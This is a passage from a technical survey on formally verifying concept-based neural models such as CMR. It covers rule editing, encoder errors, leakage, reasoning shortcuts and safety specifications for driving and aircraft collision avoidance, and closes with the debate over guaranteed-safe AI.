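*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats the selector as a sidechannel, a path by which the photograph can affect the answer without passing through the concepts. It compares the model's normal answers with those from a concept-only mode. For CMR, the concept-only answer is "yes" if any rule in the rulebook is true. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two answers match.

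The score is an estimate from a sample. The paper's example is 60% agreement on 1,000 test images, with a stated 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper uses, gives a wider interval of about 56% to 64%.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the concepts contained everything needed for the task. Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty for disagreement between the two modes during training, and a developer can set its strength. The loss in accuracy can be small. On CelebA, the best version of a different model with a linear task predictor reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it.

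Using the concept-only mode in the deployed model would make proofs much stronger. The formula becomes y ↔ (rule 1 ∨ rule 2 ∨ …), which gives exactly one answer for each combination of labels. Because one true rule is now enough for a "yes", the formula implies that a model that detects a 2 and a 1 outputs the sum 3, which could not be proved from T.

However, the rulebooks have to be trained for this mode. With the published CelebA rules, it would label as "male" every face without the label "bald" or "blond hair", including the faces of nearly all women with dark hair. With the published review rules, it would label every review both positive and negative.

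### Editing the rules

A failed prohibition is the easiest defect to repair. Adding "bald must be absent" to the short rule for black hair removes all 256 countermodels, and the proof of Bald → ¬Black_Hair then succeeds under the same background constraint. If the model is not retrained, this edit can change answers only for faces labelled "bald", and only from "yes" to "no".

If all 256 countermodels were spurious, the edit would therefore change none of the model's outputs. The engineer can make the edit without first checking whether they are spurious. The edit produces the same outputs as a filter that blocks "black hair" for admissible bald faces, but the restriction is visible in the rulebook.

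To enforce a property whose premise has several concepts, such as "if a and b, never output y", the engineer can filter the output to block y only for inputs with both a and b. Requiring a to be absent in every rule that allows y would also enforce the property, but it would block y for inputs with a and without b too.

Removing a condition is riskier. To repair the output "male", an engineer might remove the baldness condition from the short rule, leaving only ¬Blond_Hair. This blocks the unwanted proof. But all three original rules gave "no" for admissible bald faces, so training did little to teach the selector which one to choose for these faces. The selector needs further training to learn when to use the edited rule, and even then T entails only that the model may classify a bald man as male.

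To make a concept irrelevant, an edit must set the probabilities of its positive and negative roles to 0, as Debot and colleagues specify for the hierarchical model H-CMR. They also write that setting the logits of these roles to 0 has this effect. But a logit is a score before conversion into a probability, and a role with a logit of 0 can still have the highest score of the three. In H-CMR, an expert can also forbid one concept from appearing in any rule for another. This removes only the direct connection, since the forbidden concept may still affect the other through a third.

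#### Adding rules and retraining

Debot and colleagues tested a larger repair on the digit sums. They limited CMR to nine rules per sum, although the sum 9 needs ten, one for each pair of digits. After 300 passes through the training data, some rules covered more than one pair. One rule for the sum 3, for example, treated four concepts as irrelevant (a 1 or a 3 in the first image, and a 2 or a 0 in the second) and required all other digits to be absent. The selector used this rule for both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0.

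The rule gives correct answers when the selector uses it only for these pairs, but it makes T too permissive. With at most one detected digit per image, nine combinations satisfy the rule. Two are the correct pairs, two are the wrong pairs 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, and the other five have at least one undetected digit. T therefore does not entail that an output of 3 matches the detected digits.

Debot and colleagues then added all but one of the missing correct rules and trained for another 100 passes. Once the added rule covered 1 + 2, the learned rule narrowed to 3 + 0. In every run, all the learned rules converged to the correct ones. This is good evidence that a few expert rules can improve the others, but the correct rules were known in advance, and no list of correct rules exists for recognizing wavy hair.

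Expert rules can come from another model as well as from a person. In a test on reviews with six concepts and one output, Debot and colleagues inserted rules from a decision tree. CMR with only these rules was more accurate than the tree because its selector could choose among them. Letting it learn 15 more rules raised accuracy significantly, to the level of a CMR that learned all its rules itself. Some of that gain may come from the kind of freedom that makes it impossible to prove anything from a rulebook, so the learned rules should be checked with the two queries before anyone relies on the inserted ones.

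On the digit sums, Debot and Marra combined their penalty with rules from a decision tree. They took the tree's rules for each sum and let CMR learn three more. This version was almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of its selector, whereas the original CMR could not achieve both at once.

### Restricting the selector or filtering the output

If the selector receives only the yes/no labels, CMR becomes a bottleneck. An engineer can then check the task predictor's complete truth table, and every countermodel shows what the predictor actually does with those labels. Leaving a sensitive attribute out of both the selector's input and the rules provably prevents that label from affecting the task predictor, although other labels may still act as proxies for it.

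For the digit sums with all ten concepts, Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the encoder's concept predictions, and the model reached 97.3% accuracy. On CelebA, the same restriction would probably remove most of CMR's 13-point lead over the bottlenecks.

Debot and Marra argue against putting a neural network between the concepts and the choice of rule, because people cannot interpret it. This is a good reason to prefer simple selectors, but it does not affect verification. H-CMR only partly meets their objection, because its selectors also receive lists of numbers that the encoder computes from the photograph.

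Filtering the output is the best option for the reviews. No small edit to the rules can make "positive" and "negative" exclusive as long as both have an always-true rule, but a program can compare the two scores and keep only the higher one. A filter is also the practical way to enforce an obligation in CMR, since T rarely entails one. But filters can contradict each other. If one requires "yes" for A and another requires "no" for C, an input with both A and C has no valid answer, so the engineer should use a solver to check whether such an input is admissible.

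### Repair guided by countermodels

These steps can form a loop in which a solver finds a countermodel, the engineer or a program edits the rule that caused it, and the solver checks again. If each edit only turns an irrelevant concept into a condition, the loop must end, because a rulebook has finitely many roles to change. It could still end with rules so narrow that the model almost always answers "no".

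Recent work uses similar loops for other systems. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) combines repair with verification for neural networks that control physical systems, and measures the total time for both in hours. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a solver to check a language model's answers about software requirements, and the model can revise each rejected answer up to five times. The experiment compared no feedback, a generic rejection, the violated requirements, and the violated requirements with a concrete counterexample. First attempts were about equally accurate in all four conditions, at 46% to 54%, but accuracy after the revisions ranged from 55.4% to 98.5% depending on the feedback. Because the experiment tested repair of individual answers rather than of a trained classifier, it does not show how well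 countermodels would work for retraining CMR.

After any repair, the engineer has to measure accuracy again, separately for the inputs that the edit affects. For the black-hair edit, these are the photographs labelled "bald", and even a large change in accuracy on them would barely move the overall figure. If the repair involved retraining, the rules may have changed, so she also has to repeat every earlier proof. The encoder may also produce different labels, so she has to recheck the background constraints.

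## Whether the concepts match the real input

The proof about wavy hair covers every face that the encoder labels bald, but most readers will take it as a statement about bald people. These groups differ when the encoder fails to label a bald person as bald, or when its "bald" output represents something else. Solver queries on T, B and P can't detect either problem, because these formulas contain only labels.

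### Encoder errors

Debot and colleagues report that CMR's encoder gets 99.7% of the concept labels right on the digit sums, 86.8% on CelebA and 85.95% on birds. The CelebA figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answers "no" would make fewer than twice as many errors.

Averages are least informative about rare concepts. Roughly 2% of CelebA's photographs are labeled "bald", and some bird concepts are true in only about 0.5% of examples. The table compares three hypothetical encoders on 100,000 photographs, 2,000 of which show bald people.

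| Encoder | Bald faces found | Other faces labelled "bald" | Accuracy | Bald faces outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never reports baldness | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 2,000 |
| cautious | 1,200 | 490 | 98.7% | 800 |
| eager | 1,900 | 2,940 | 97.0% | 100 |

The eager encoder has the lowest accuracy, but the proof covers far more bald faces when this encoder supplies the labels. The encoder also wrongly labels 2,940 people with hair as bald. These errors cannot violate the prohibition, but they make the rules block "wavy hair" for those people.

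With the first encoder, the model satisfies Bald → ¬Wavy_Hair vacuously, because the encoder never produces an assignment with "bald". The earlier solver query for vacuous properties misses this because it only checks whether T and B allow such an assignment, and they do. To detect the problem, the engineer has to run the encoder on photographs of bald people and count how often it outputs "bald".

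Balanced accuracy exposes such encoders. It averages the share of positive cases found and the share of negative cases recognised, so an encoder that never reports baldness scores 50%. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, trained CMR on CelebAMask-HQ, a version of CelebA with outlines of the parts of each face. Its balanced concept accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary bottleneck. If an encoder with that score recognises 95% of the negative cases, it finds only about 58% of the positive ones. (The different setup rules out a direct comparison with the 86.8%.)

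CMR's final answers were still slightly more accurate than the bottleneck's (84.7% against 84.0%). Colamonaco and colleagues attribute this to the selector, which lets CMR answer correctly without good concepts. High task accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good.

#### What remains of the guarantee

A real bald face can get the output "wavy hair" only if the encoder misses the baldness. The share of photographs that violate the intended property is therefore at most the share in which the encoder misses baldness. For the cautious encoder, this upper bound is 0.8% of all photographs, or 40% of photographs of bald people, which is the more relevant figure for a bald person.

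Both numbers come from a sample, so this part of the argument is ordinary testing. If the encoder detects baldness in all 300 randomly chosen bald faces, an engineer can be 95% confident that it misses baldness in fewer than about 1% of bald faces. Collecting 300 bald faces takes about 15,000 random photographs. The test result does not carry over to a different camera or population, whereas the proof about the rules does.

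#### Properties with several concepts

A property such as "if a and b, never output y" can fail in reality if the encoder gets either label wrong. Let e₁, …, e_k be the shares of photographs on which it mislabels each of the k concepts in the property. By the union bound, at least one of the labels is wrong on at most

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k

of the photographs. This holds even if the errors tend to occur together. The table shows the share of photographs on which all k labels are guaranteed to be right, assuming the same error rate for every concept.

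| Error per concept | 2 concepts | 7 concepts | 12 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% (average for the digit sums) | 99.5% | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| 13.2% (average for CelebA) | 73.6% | 7.6% | no guarantee |

At CelebA's average error rate, the bound is useless for a property that mentions all twelve concepts. Properties with short premises are therefore easier to trust, as well as to read.

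The digit sums show how loose the bound can be. With 20 labels per pair of images, the bound allows errors in up to 5.2% of the pairs. But misreading a digit usually makes two labels wrong, the true digit's and the reported digit's, so about 2.6% of the pairs should contain a misread digit. That is close to the 2.75% of sums that CMR got wrong. When Debot and colleagues replaced the encoder's labels with the true ones, CMR got every sum right.

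Errors can also concentrate in the cases a property covers. An encoder may detect beards and scarves reliably when they appear separately but miss beards under scarves. The engineer should measure the encoder's error rate on photographs that satisfy the property's whole premise, though these may be hard to find if the premise has many conditions.

### Leakage

A soft concept can leak information unrelated to the concept, as in the earlier example of an encoder that gives bald men and bald women slightly different probabilities. Twelve probabilities rounded to two decimal places can carry almost 80 bits, while twelve yes/no labels can carry at most 12.

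In Vemuri and colleagues' bird experiment, thresholding the concepts lowered a linear predictor's accuracy by almost 12 points, which suggests how much predictors use the extra information. Not all of this information is leakage, since a probability of 0.6 for "grey wing" may also reflect uncertainty about the wing.

Correcting the labels by hand is a more direct test. In the digit task, the two digits determine the sum, so a predictor that relies only on the meaning of the labels should make no errors once the labels are correct. Debot and colleagues ran this test on four models, all with hard concepts. The table gives the percentage of correct sums.

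| Model | Predicted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, neural network | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| CMR | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 92.4 | 94.7 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.7 | 94.1 |

The last two models still got more than 5% of the sums wrong. Besides the labels, both use lists of numbers computed from the image, and correcting a label does not correct everything in these lists. Insufficient training could also explain some of the errors, but the result shows that hard labels are not enough when the predictor has another source of information, as CMR does on CelebA through its selector.

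Hard labels can leak as well. Twelve binary labels can distinguish 4,096 cases, while CelebA's three outputs have only eight possible combinations. An encoder could label some sharp photographs of men "blurry", lowering concept accuracy only slightly, and a rule could then use that label to predict "male". CMR's training allows this because on CelebA, birds and reviews, the rules are learned from the encoder's predicted labels instead of the true ones. An engineer can check for the problem by comparing how often the encoder labels equally sharp photographs of men and women "blurry". A large difference means that "blurry" carries information about sex, whether through leakage or through an ordinary bias in the encoder.

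### Reasoning shortcuts

A concept can also have the wrong meaning. In a reasoning shortcut, a model gives the right answers and satisfies every logical constraint, but its concepts represent something other than what they are named for. This happens mainly when developers train the model only on final answers, without concept labels.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small case. A network has to learn to read images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only training signal is that the labels for a 0 and a 3 must add up to 3, as must the labels for a 1 and a 2. If every digit gets a different label, eight ways of labelling the images satisfy both constraints:

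| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The developer intended only the first row, and the other seven are shortcuts. Suppose a solver proves "if the digit is 1, never open the valve" for a controller that uses these labels. If the network has learned the second row, it gives the label "1" to images of a 2. The theorem is still true of the label, but it rules out opening the valve for images of a 2.

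*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) mentions a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car has to stop for both, so the confusion causes no errors in training. It becomes dangerous when the two call for different actions.

#### When the rules are learned too

Earlier work on shortcuts assumed fixed rules. Bortolotti and colleagues study models that learn both the concepts and the rules, and describe such a model with two functions, α and β. The function α maps each combination of true concepts to learned concepts, and β computes the answer from those. The model has the intended meaning if α only renames or reorders the true concepts and β undoes this before applying the correct rule. A model that fits the training data perfectly in any other way has a joint reasoning shortcut.

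Many more shortcuts are possible when the model has to learn the rules. For the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, there are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which none can occur. It assumes that

1. the input determines the true concepts,
2. the true concepts determine the answer, and
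3. the predictor cannot become more confident by spreading probability over two combinations of concepts with different answers.

Suppose also that the task has no deterministic joint shortcut, meaning one in which α and β always give definite values. Then the concepts have their intended meaning in every model that satisfies the third assumption and fits the training distribution as well as possible. This result is global, but it applies only to a perfect fit. CelebA fails the second assumption because the twelve concepts do not determine whether someone has wavy hair.

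The experimental results depend heavily on the task. The table gives F1 scores for three models trained without concept labels. An F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false detections. DeepProbLog combines neural networks with logical rules.

| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Odd sum: answers | Odd sum: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
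| DeepProbLog variant, rule learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Knowing the exact sum is enough to determine the digits. If the rule is fixed, the model gets a sum of 0 for a pair of zeros only if it reads both images as 0, and the other digits can be worked out from there. Knowing only whether the sum is odd does not distinguish a 3 from a 7, so a model can treat them as the same digit and still answer correctly.

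#### Why concept labels are not enough

CMR trains on labels for every concept, which rules out the swaps in the digit example. Its rules can still be wrong for combinations missing from the training data. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with a bottleneck trained on every kind of digit pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can get all the training pairs right by replacing even digits with 0 and odd digits with 1, then subtracting the second number from the first. This gives −1 for every missing pair, where the right answer is 1. The table shows the F1 scores of the answers.

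| Extra training signal | Familiar kinds of pairs | Even digit, then odd digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| correct answers for true concepts | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With concept labels alone, the model read the digits but had not learned the right rule for the missing pairs. Formal verification can catch this kind of error. Once the labels reliably mean digits, an engineer can run the predictor on all 100 combinations and compare its answers with the correct ones, without any images of the 25 missing pairs. Without concept labels, she would not know which output stands for which digit, so she could not write the property to verify.

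#### A test for shortcuts

Takemura and colleagues use a solver to check whether a set of training constraints allows shortcuts. Their program first confirms that the intended labelling satisfies the constraints, then excludes that labelling and searches for another that does. If none exists, the constraints determine the meaning of the labels. Deciding whether they do is coNP-complete, as is deciding whether a propositional formula has no satisfying assignment.

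A quicker test, which is necessary but not sufficient, is to check whether swapping any two labels breaks a constraint. Suppose the constraints require the labels for images of 0, 1 and 2 to increase by one from each image to the next, with 0 following 2. Every swap breaks a constraint, but the labels 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy them all.

If the program finds a shortcut, it adds the correct label for one kind of image where the shortcut differs from the intended labelling, then searches again. In the four-digit case, requiring the label 1 for images of a 1 leaves only the first and third rows of the table. (The paper's introduction says that four labellings remain, but its constraints allow only two.) Adding the correct label for images of a 0 leaves only the intended labelling.

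The test is global in that it considers every possible relabelling, but it examines the training constraints, not the trained network. It assumes that the network treats all images of a digit alike, so it cannot detect an encoder that misclassifies some of them. For CMR, the test would find nothing, because the concept labels already specify what each concept is supposed to mean.

### Inspecting what a concept responds to

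Even when every concept has labels, the encoder may respond to something that merely appears alongside the concept. Colamonaco and colleagues give the example of a concept called "has stripes" that really depends on the background. Their Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM) lets people look for such errors.

A segmentation network cuts the photograph into parts, such as the hair. A second network compares each part with a fixed set of learned prototypes and gives the prototypes weights that add up to 1. Each prototype has an image and a probability for every concept. The model averages these probabilities using the weights and thresholds the result. A table of all prototypes therefore shows what each concept depends on, and a person can check whether the prototypes for "blond hair" show blond hair.

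To keep the prototype images accurate, the model recomputes each prototype's internal numbers from its image, so those numbers cannot contain anything the image does not show. Halfway through training, it also replaces every prototype with the most similar part of a real training image.

Inspecting the prototypes also helps people repair the model. On coloured digits with deliberately wrong training labels, deleting the bad prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. On CelebAMask-HQ, the PGCM's balanced concept accuracy was 78.5%, between CMR's and the bottleneck's, and its task accuracy was 83.0%, slightly below both. More prototypes improve accuracy but give people more to inspect.

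One could also use the table to prove some background constraints, although Colamonaco and colleagues do not. Suppose that, for every prototype, the probabilities of "bald" and "blond hair" add up to at most 1. The same is then true of any weighted average of the prototypes, so the two probabilities cannot both exceed 0.5. This holds for every possible image, including noise, as long as both labels come from the same image part. The weakest assumption behind the wavy-hair proof, that the twelve labels never all occur together, would hold if no prototype's twelve probabilities added up to more than 6.

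Inspection cannot prove that the label "bald" matches real baldness. The weights depend on how a neural network measures similarity, and they add up to 1 even for an image that resembles no prototype. A person who approves the table has seen the typical cases of each concept but not the borderline ones.

### Searching for inputs that break a property

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes searching for small changes to an image that make a network violate a rule about concepts. It is a position paper with short proofs and a plan for experiments, but no experimental results.

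Their method works on ordinary trained networks. For each concept, a developer trains a small linear detector on the numbers in one of the network's hidden layers. The rule then becomes an arithmetic expression. For "if red and octagonal, then stop sign", one option is to measure the violation as

p(red) × p(octagonal) × (1 − p(stop sign)).

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "red", 0.8 to "octagonal" and 0.95 to "stop sign", the violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.036. A program makes small changes to the pixels of a real photograph to increase this number until the network detects something red and octagonal but no stop sign.

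The search covers only the neighbourhood of the given photograph, and failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the outputs that violate such a rule are a subset of those that count as successes in a standard attack on "stop sign". They expect this smaller search space to make attacks more efficient, but it could also make them harder, since fewer outputs count as successes.

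Given the background constraint and CMR's proof, an attacker can succeed only by making the encoder drop the label "bald". Dankworth and Schwalbe expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic, because concept detectors are imprecise. An engineer testing CMR should therefore start from photographs that people have labeled "bald" and search for small changes that remove that label from the encoder's output and produce "wavy hair".

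Mangal and colleagues avoid training a detector for each concept by using a vision-language model, which places images and text in a common space. They measure the concept "wheels" by the similarity between a photograph and the word. Dankworth and Schwalbe object that words can be ambiguous and that such a model may not separate visually similar concepts such as "circle" and "octagon". They also point out that the approach uses a single layer, where simple visual concepts may no longer be clearly represented. A proof at that layer can cover every photograph whose internal numbers fall in a chosen region, rather than a single image, but it still depends on how the vision-language model represents "wheels".

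### Verifying the encoder and the rules together

For a single photograph, a local proof about the encoder can connect CMR's rules to a real face. Suppose a person confirms that the photograph shows a bald man, and a neural network verifier proves that the encoder keeps the label "bald" and never adds the label "blurry" if every colour value changes by at most 1/255. The background constraint that not all twelve labels occur together then holds for all these images, and so does the prohibition, which means that none of them can get the output "wavy hair".

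The verifier can ignore the selector, but it has to analyse the whole encoder, including ResNet18. This may be feasible, because tools in the verification competition have handled larger networks when checking small changes to one photograph. The guarantee is local, so an engineer would need a separate proof for every photograph.

With soft concepts, the verifier has to pass ranges of probabilities to the rule. Take the rule e ∧ ¬b, and suppose that near a given photograph the probability of "earrings" stays between 0.8 and 1 and the probability of "bald" stays between 0.6 and 0.9. The rule's score is then between 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the answer stays "no". These limits are safe but may be too wide, because there may be no single image that produces both the highest probability of earrings and the lowest probability of baldness. A verifier that analyses the encoder and the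 rule as one system can account for how the two probabilities vary together, but it has to solve a larger query.

A global version needs a second detector as a reference, like the specification networks of Xie and colleagues. If a verifier proves that the encoder labels every image bald that an independent detector g recognises as bald, the two proofs form a chain:

g recognises baldness → the encoder labels the face bald → the model does not output "wavy hair".

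The second step still needs the background constraint. The chain covers every image, but the first step is far harder to prove than its local counterpart. With the chain, whether the concepts match the real input depends on g instead of the encoder. If both networks fail to recognize bald men in hats as bald, the proof can succeed without guaranteeing the property for these men.

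## Using such proofs in a safety specification

A safety specification lists what a system must and must not do. For a car, one entry might be "brake when a pedestrian is present". Debot and colleagues use "pedestrian present" and "press brakes" to explain concept models in their paper on the hierarchical model H-CMR, though they do not train one for driving. Whether an engineer can prove the requirement depends on which of the two the model predicts.

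### Making braking the default

Suppose a driving model has four concepts: a pedestrian (p), a red light (r), a vehicle close ahead (v), and a vehicle ahead that is moving away (m). A CMR model that predicts "brake" could learn three sensible rules:

brake ← p

brake ← r

brake ← v ∧ ¬m

As with the digit sums, every rule is correct, but T does not entail the obligation p → brake, because the selector may choose the red-light rule when there is a pedestrian but no red light.

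The engineer can instead train the model to predict "keep speed" and program the car to brake whenever the answer is "no". The rules for the same policy are:

keep speed ← ¬p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬v

keep speed ← ¬p ∧ ¬r ∧ m

The requirement is now the prohibition p → ¬keep speed. Both rules require the pedestrian to be absent, so T entails it without any background constraint. The two rulebooks would give identical behavior if one true rule were always enough for a "yes". With a free selector, they guarantee very different things:

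| Rulebook | Label combinations | T forces braking | T allows both | T forces keeping speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brake" | all 16 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| "brake" | 8 with a pedestrian | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| "keep speed" | all 16 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| "keep speed" | 8 with a pedestrian | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The drawback is that the car may brake on an empty road. This is one of the two combinations that the second rulebook leaves open, because the selector may choose the rule that requires a vehicle moving away. "Never brake on an empty road" is therefore now the obligation that T does not entail. This is a safety problem too, because sudden braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision.

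Using both rulebooks together does not remove the conflict. "Keep speed" is provably "no" with a pedestrian ahead, and "brake" is provably "no" on an empty road, but in each situation the other action may be "no" as well. The program needs one default for both situations. Slowing down gently and alerting the driver would be a compromise that fully satisfies neither requirement.

Whether a trained model learns ¬p in every rule depends on its data. Since CMR's training favours conditions on constant concepts, ¬p should appear if the recorded drivers never kept their speed with a pedestrian present. But drivers routinely keep their speed when passing people on pavements. If "pedestrian present" includes those people, the proof will probably fail, and a car that satisfied the requirement would be useless in a city. The engineer needs a narrower concept, such as "pedestrian in the car's path or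 about to enter it", which is harder to label because annotators have to judge what a person will do next.

Intermediate concepts can bring the obligation back. Suppose an H-CMR model keeps its speed only if there is no "danger in front". The proof must then show that "danger in front" is true whenever there is a pedestrian, which is an obligation on the rules for that concept. Replacing the concept with "path clear" avoids this if every rule for "keep speed" requires a clear path and every rule for "path clear" requires no pedestrian. The proof then consists of two prohibitions.

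### What else needs evidence

Engineers often present the evidence for a system's safety as a safety case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on specific evidence. The proof supports one claim in it: if the encoder reports a pedestrian, the task predictor does not output "keep speed". To conclude that the car brakes for pedestrians in time to be safe, the engineer also has to show that

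1. the encoder rarely misses a pedestrian,
2. any background constraints hold for the encoder's labels,
3. the deployed program behaves as the formula describes, and
4. the list of requirements is complete.

The miss rate has to come from testing. If a fleet encounters 50,000 pedestrians in its path each day and the encoder misses one in a thousand, the proof does not cover 50 of them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent encounters without a miss. Thirty video frames of the same man in a dark coat do not count as thirty encounters, because an encoder that misses him in one frame will probably miss him in the next.

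One way to include such errors in the argument is to replace the perception network with a deliberately pessimistic statistical model and calculate how often the whole system fails. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) belongs to this line of work. The resulting guarantee is a probability that depends on how well the statistical model represents the conditions on the road.

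Background constraints are most dangerous when they are almost always true. Suppose the rulebook also contains "keep speed on a motorway if no vehicle is close ahead". This rule does not mention pedestrians, so the proof fails until the engineer adds the constraint that there are no pedestrians on motorways. The proof then succeeds, but it does not cover a driver who has got out of a broken-down car. It is better to add ¬p to the rule, which makes the constraint unnecessary.

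The surrounding program also has to brake when the model gives no answer. If the camera freezes and the program keeps using the model's last output, it can keep following "keep speed" after a pedestrian appears. The formula describes only how one set of labels leads to one answer, so it cannot reveal this error.

A car whose program satisfies the requirement can still hit someone, because the requirement does not mention distance. At 50 km/h, a car that decelerates at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If the encoder first detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, the car brakes as proved but still hits her. The specification may also omit cyclists, animals, or a police officer waving the car through. A solver can check all the listed requirements but cannot identify missing ones.

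The proof makes testing easier. It shows that the rules respond correctly to a reported pedestrian in every combination of labels, so testers can concentrate on the encoder and don't have to try the rules in rare situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out while the vehicle ahead pulls away.

### Concept-level checks so far

In the CMR paper, Debot and colleagues leave tests in "more realistic, safety critical domains" to future work. Their experiments with H-CMR a year later used images of birds and digits, and a standard set of small photographs. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have verified a CMR rulebook in driving, medicine or aviation.

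The closest work on concepts is by Mangal and colleagues, who checked rules about trucks and cars. But their network classifies everyday photographs from the RIVAL-10 dataset and does not control a vehicle. In medicine, the arthritis model of Koh and colleagues has a suitable form, but they did not use it for proofs. Researchers are also pursuing proofs about driving itself. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) concerns end-to-end steering under conditions that no test drive covered. In end-to-end steering, a single network turns camera images into steering commands.

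### Aircraft collision avoidance

Verification has progressed much further for ACAS Xu, the networks that issue turn advice to aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) formulated ten properties for them in *Reluplex*. One of these forbids the answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Its premise specifies

- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet,
- a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead,
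- an almost opposite heading, and
- speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second.

Like the rewritten braking requirement, this property forbids the permissive answer. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks they tested it on.

No concept encoder is needed, because distance, angle and speed are already the network's inputs. These measurements can be wrong too, but an engineer can allow for the error by widening the range. If the distance may be off by 100 feet, she proves the property for 1,400 to 1,900 feet. A yes/no label has no comparable margin, because the encoder outputs "no pedestrian" both when the road is empty and when it has missed someone.

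Even with physical inputs, the list of requirements is incomplete. At the speeds in the property, the two aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so the advice has less than a second to help. Showing that the aircraft avoid a collision requires analysing the whole sequence of advice, movement and new advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed this sequence and found collisions, even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every instruction immediately and an intruder that flies straight.

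### What standards accept

Aviation has long accepted formal proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, lets developers replace some tests with proofs if they justify that the method is sound. This works well when engineers can trace each requirement to particular lines of code, but they cannot trace requirements to an encoder's learned parameters in the same way.

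The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence that a trained model is stable and robust. Developers also have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. A proof about CMR's rules would not meet those requirements.

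The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to select and apply formal methods when assessing the robustness of neural networks. One of its criteria, reachability, concerns which outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. A proof about CMR addresses reachability if the concept labels count as the inputs, but an assessor could reasonably object that the deployed system's inputs are photographs.

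ISO 21448 covers road vehicle hazards that arise without any malfunction, for instance when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. A proof about the rules does little to address these hazards, since they come mainly from the encoder.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes going beyond checking a rulebook to giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Its framework has three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The braking proof has a small specification and a verifier but no model of the world, because nothing in T describes how long a car takes to stop or where a pedestrian will walk.

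In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this missing component is the main obstacle. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed. An analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to programming and software, so even perfect verification of the code would leave about 80% of the risk.

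Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious harms. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. For misinformation, even the specification is unclear, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

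According to a comment published with the essay, Dickson attacks a stronger claim than his opponents make. They propose, for example, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Checking an order against a specified list is much easier than predicting the effects of arbitrary DNA. But the narrower guarantee protects against less, since a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass.

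Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson criticises, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable rather than verify arbitrary ones. He expects AI to make the necessary proofs easy to produce. CMR is a small example of this strategy, because its designers chose a task predictor that a solver can analyse.

Another participant accepted the strategy for a program's own behavior but not for its effects on everything else. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that its ordinary messages never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would have to describe every system the program might contact. By this standard, "never keep speed when the encoder reports a pedestrian" is a good candidate for proof, but "never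 injure anyone" is not.

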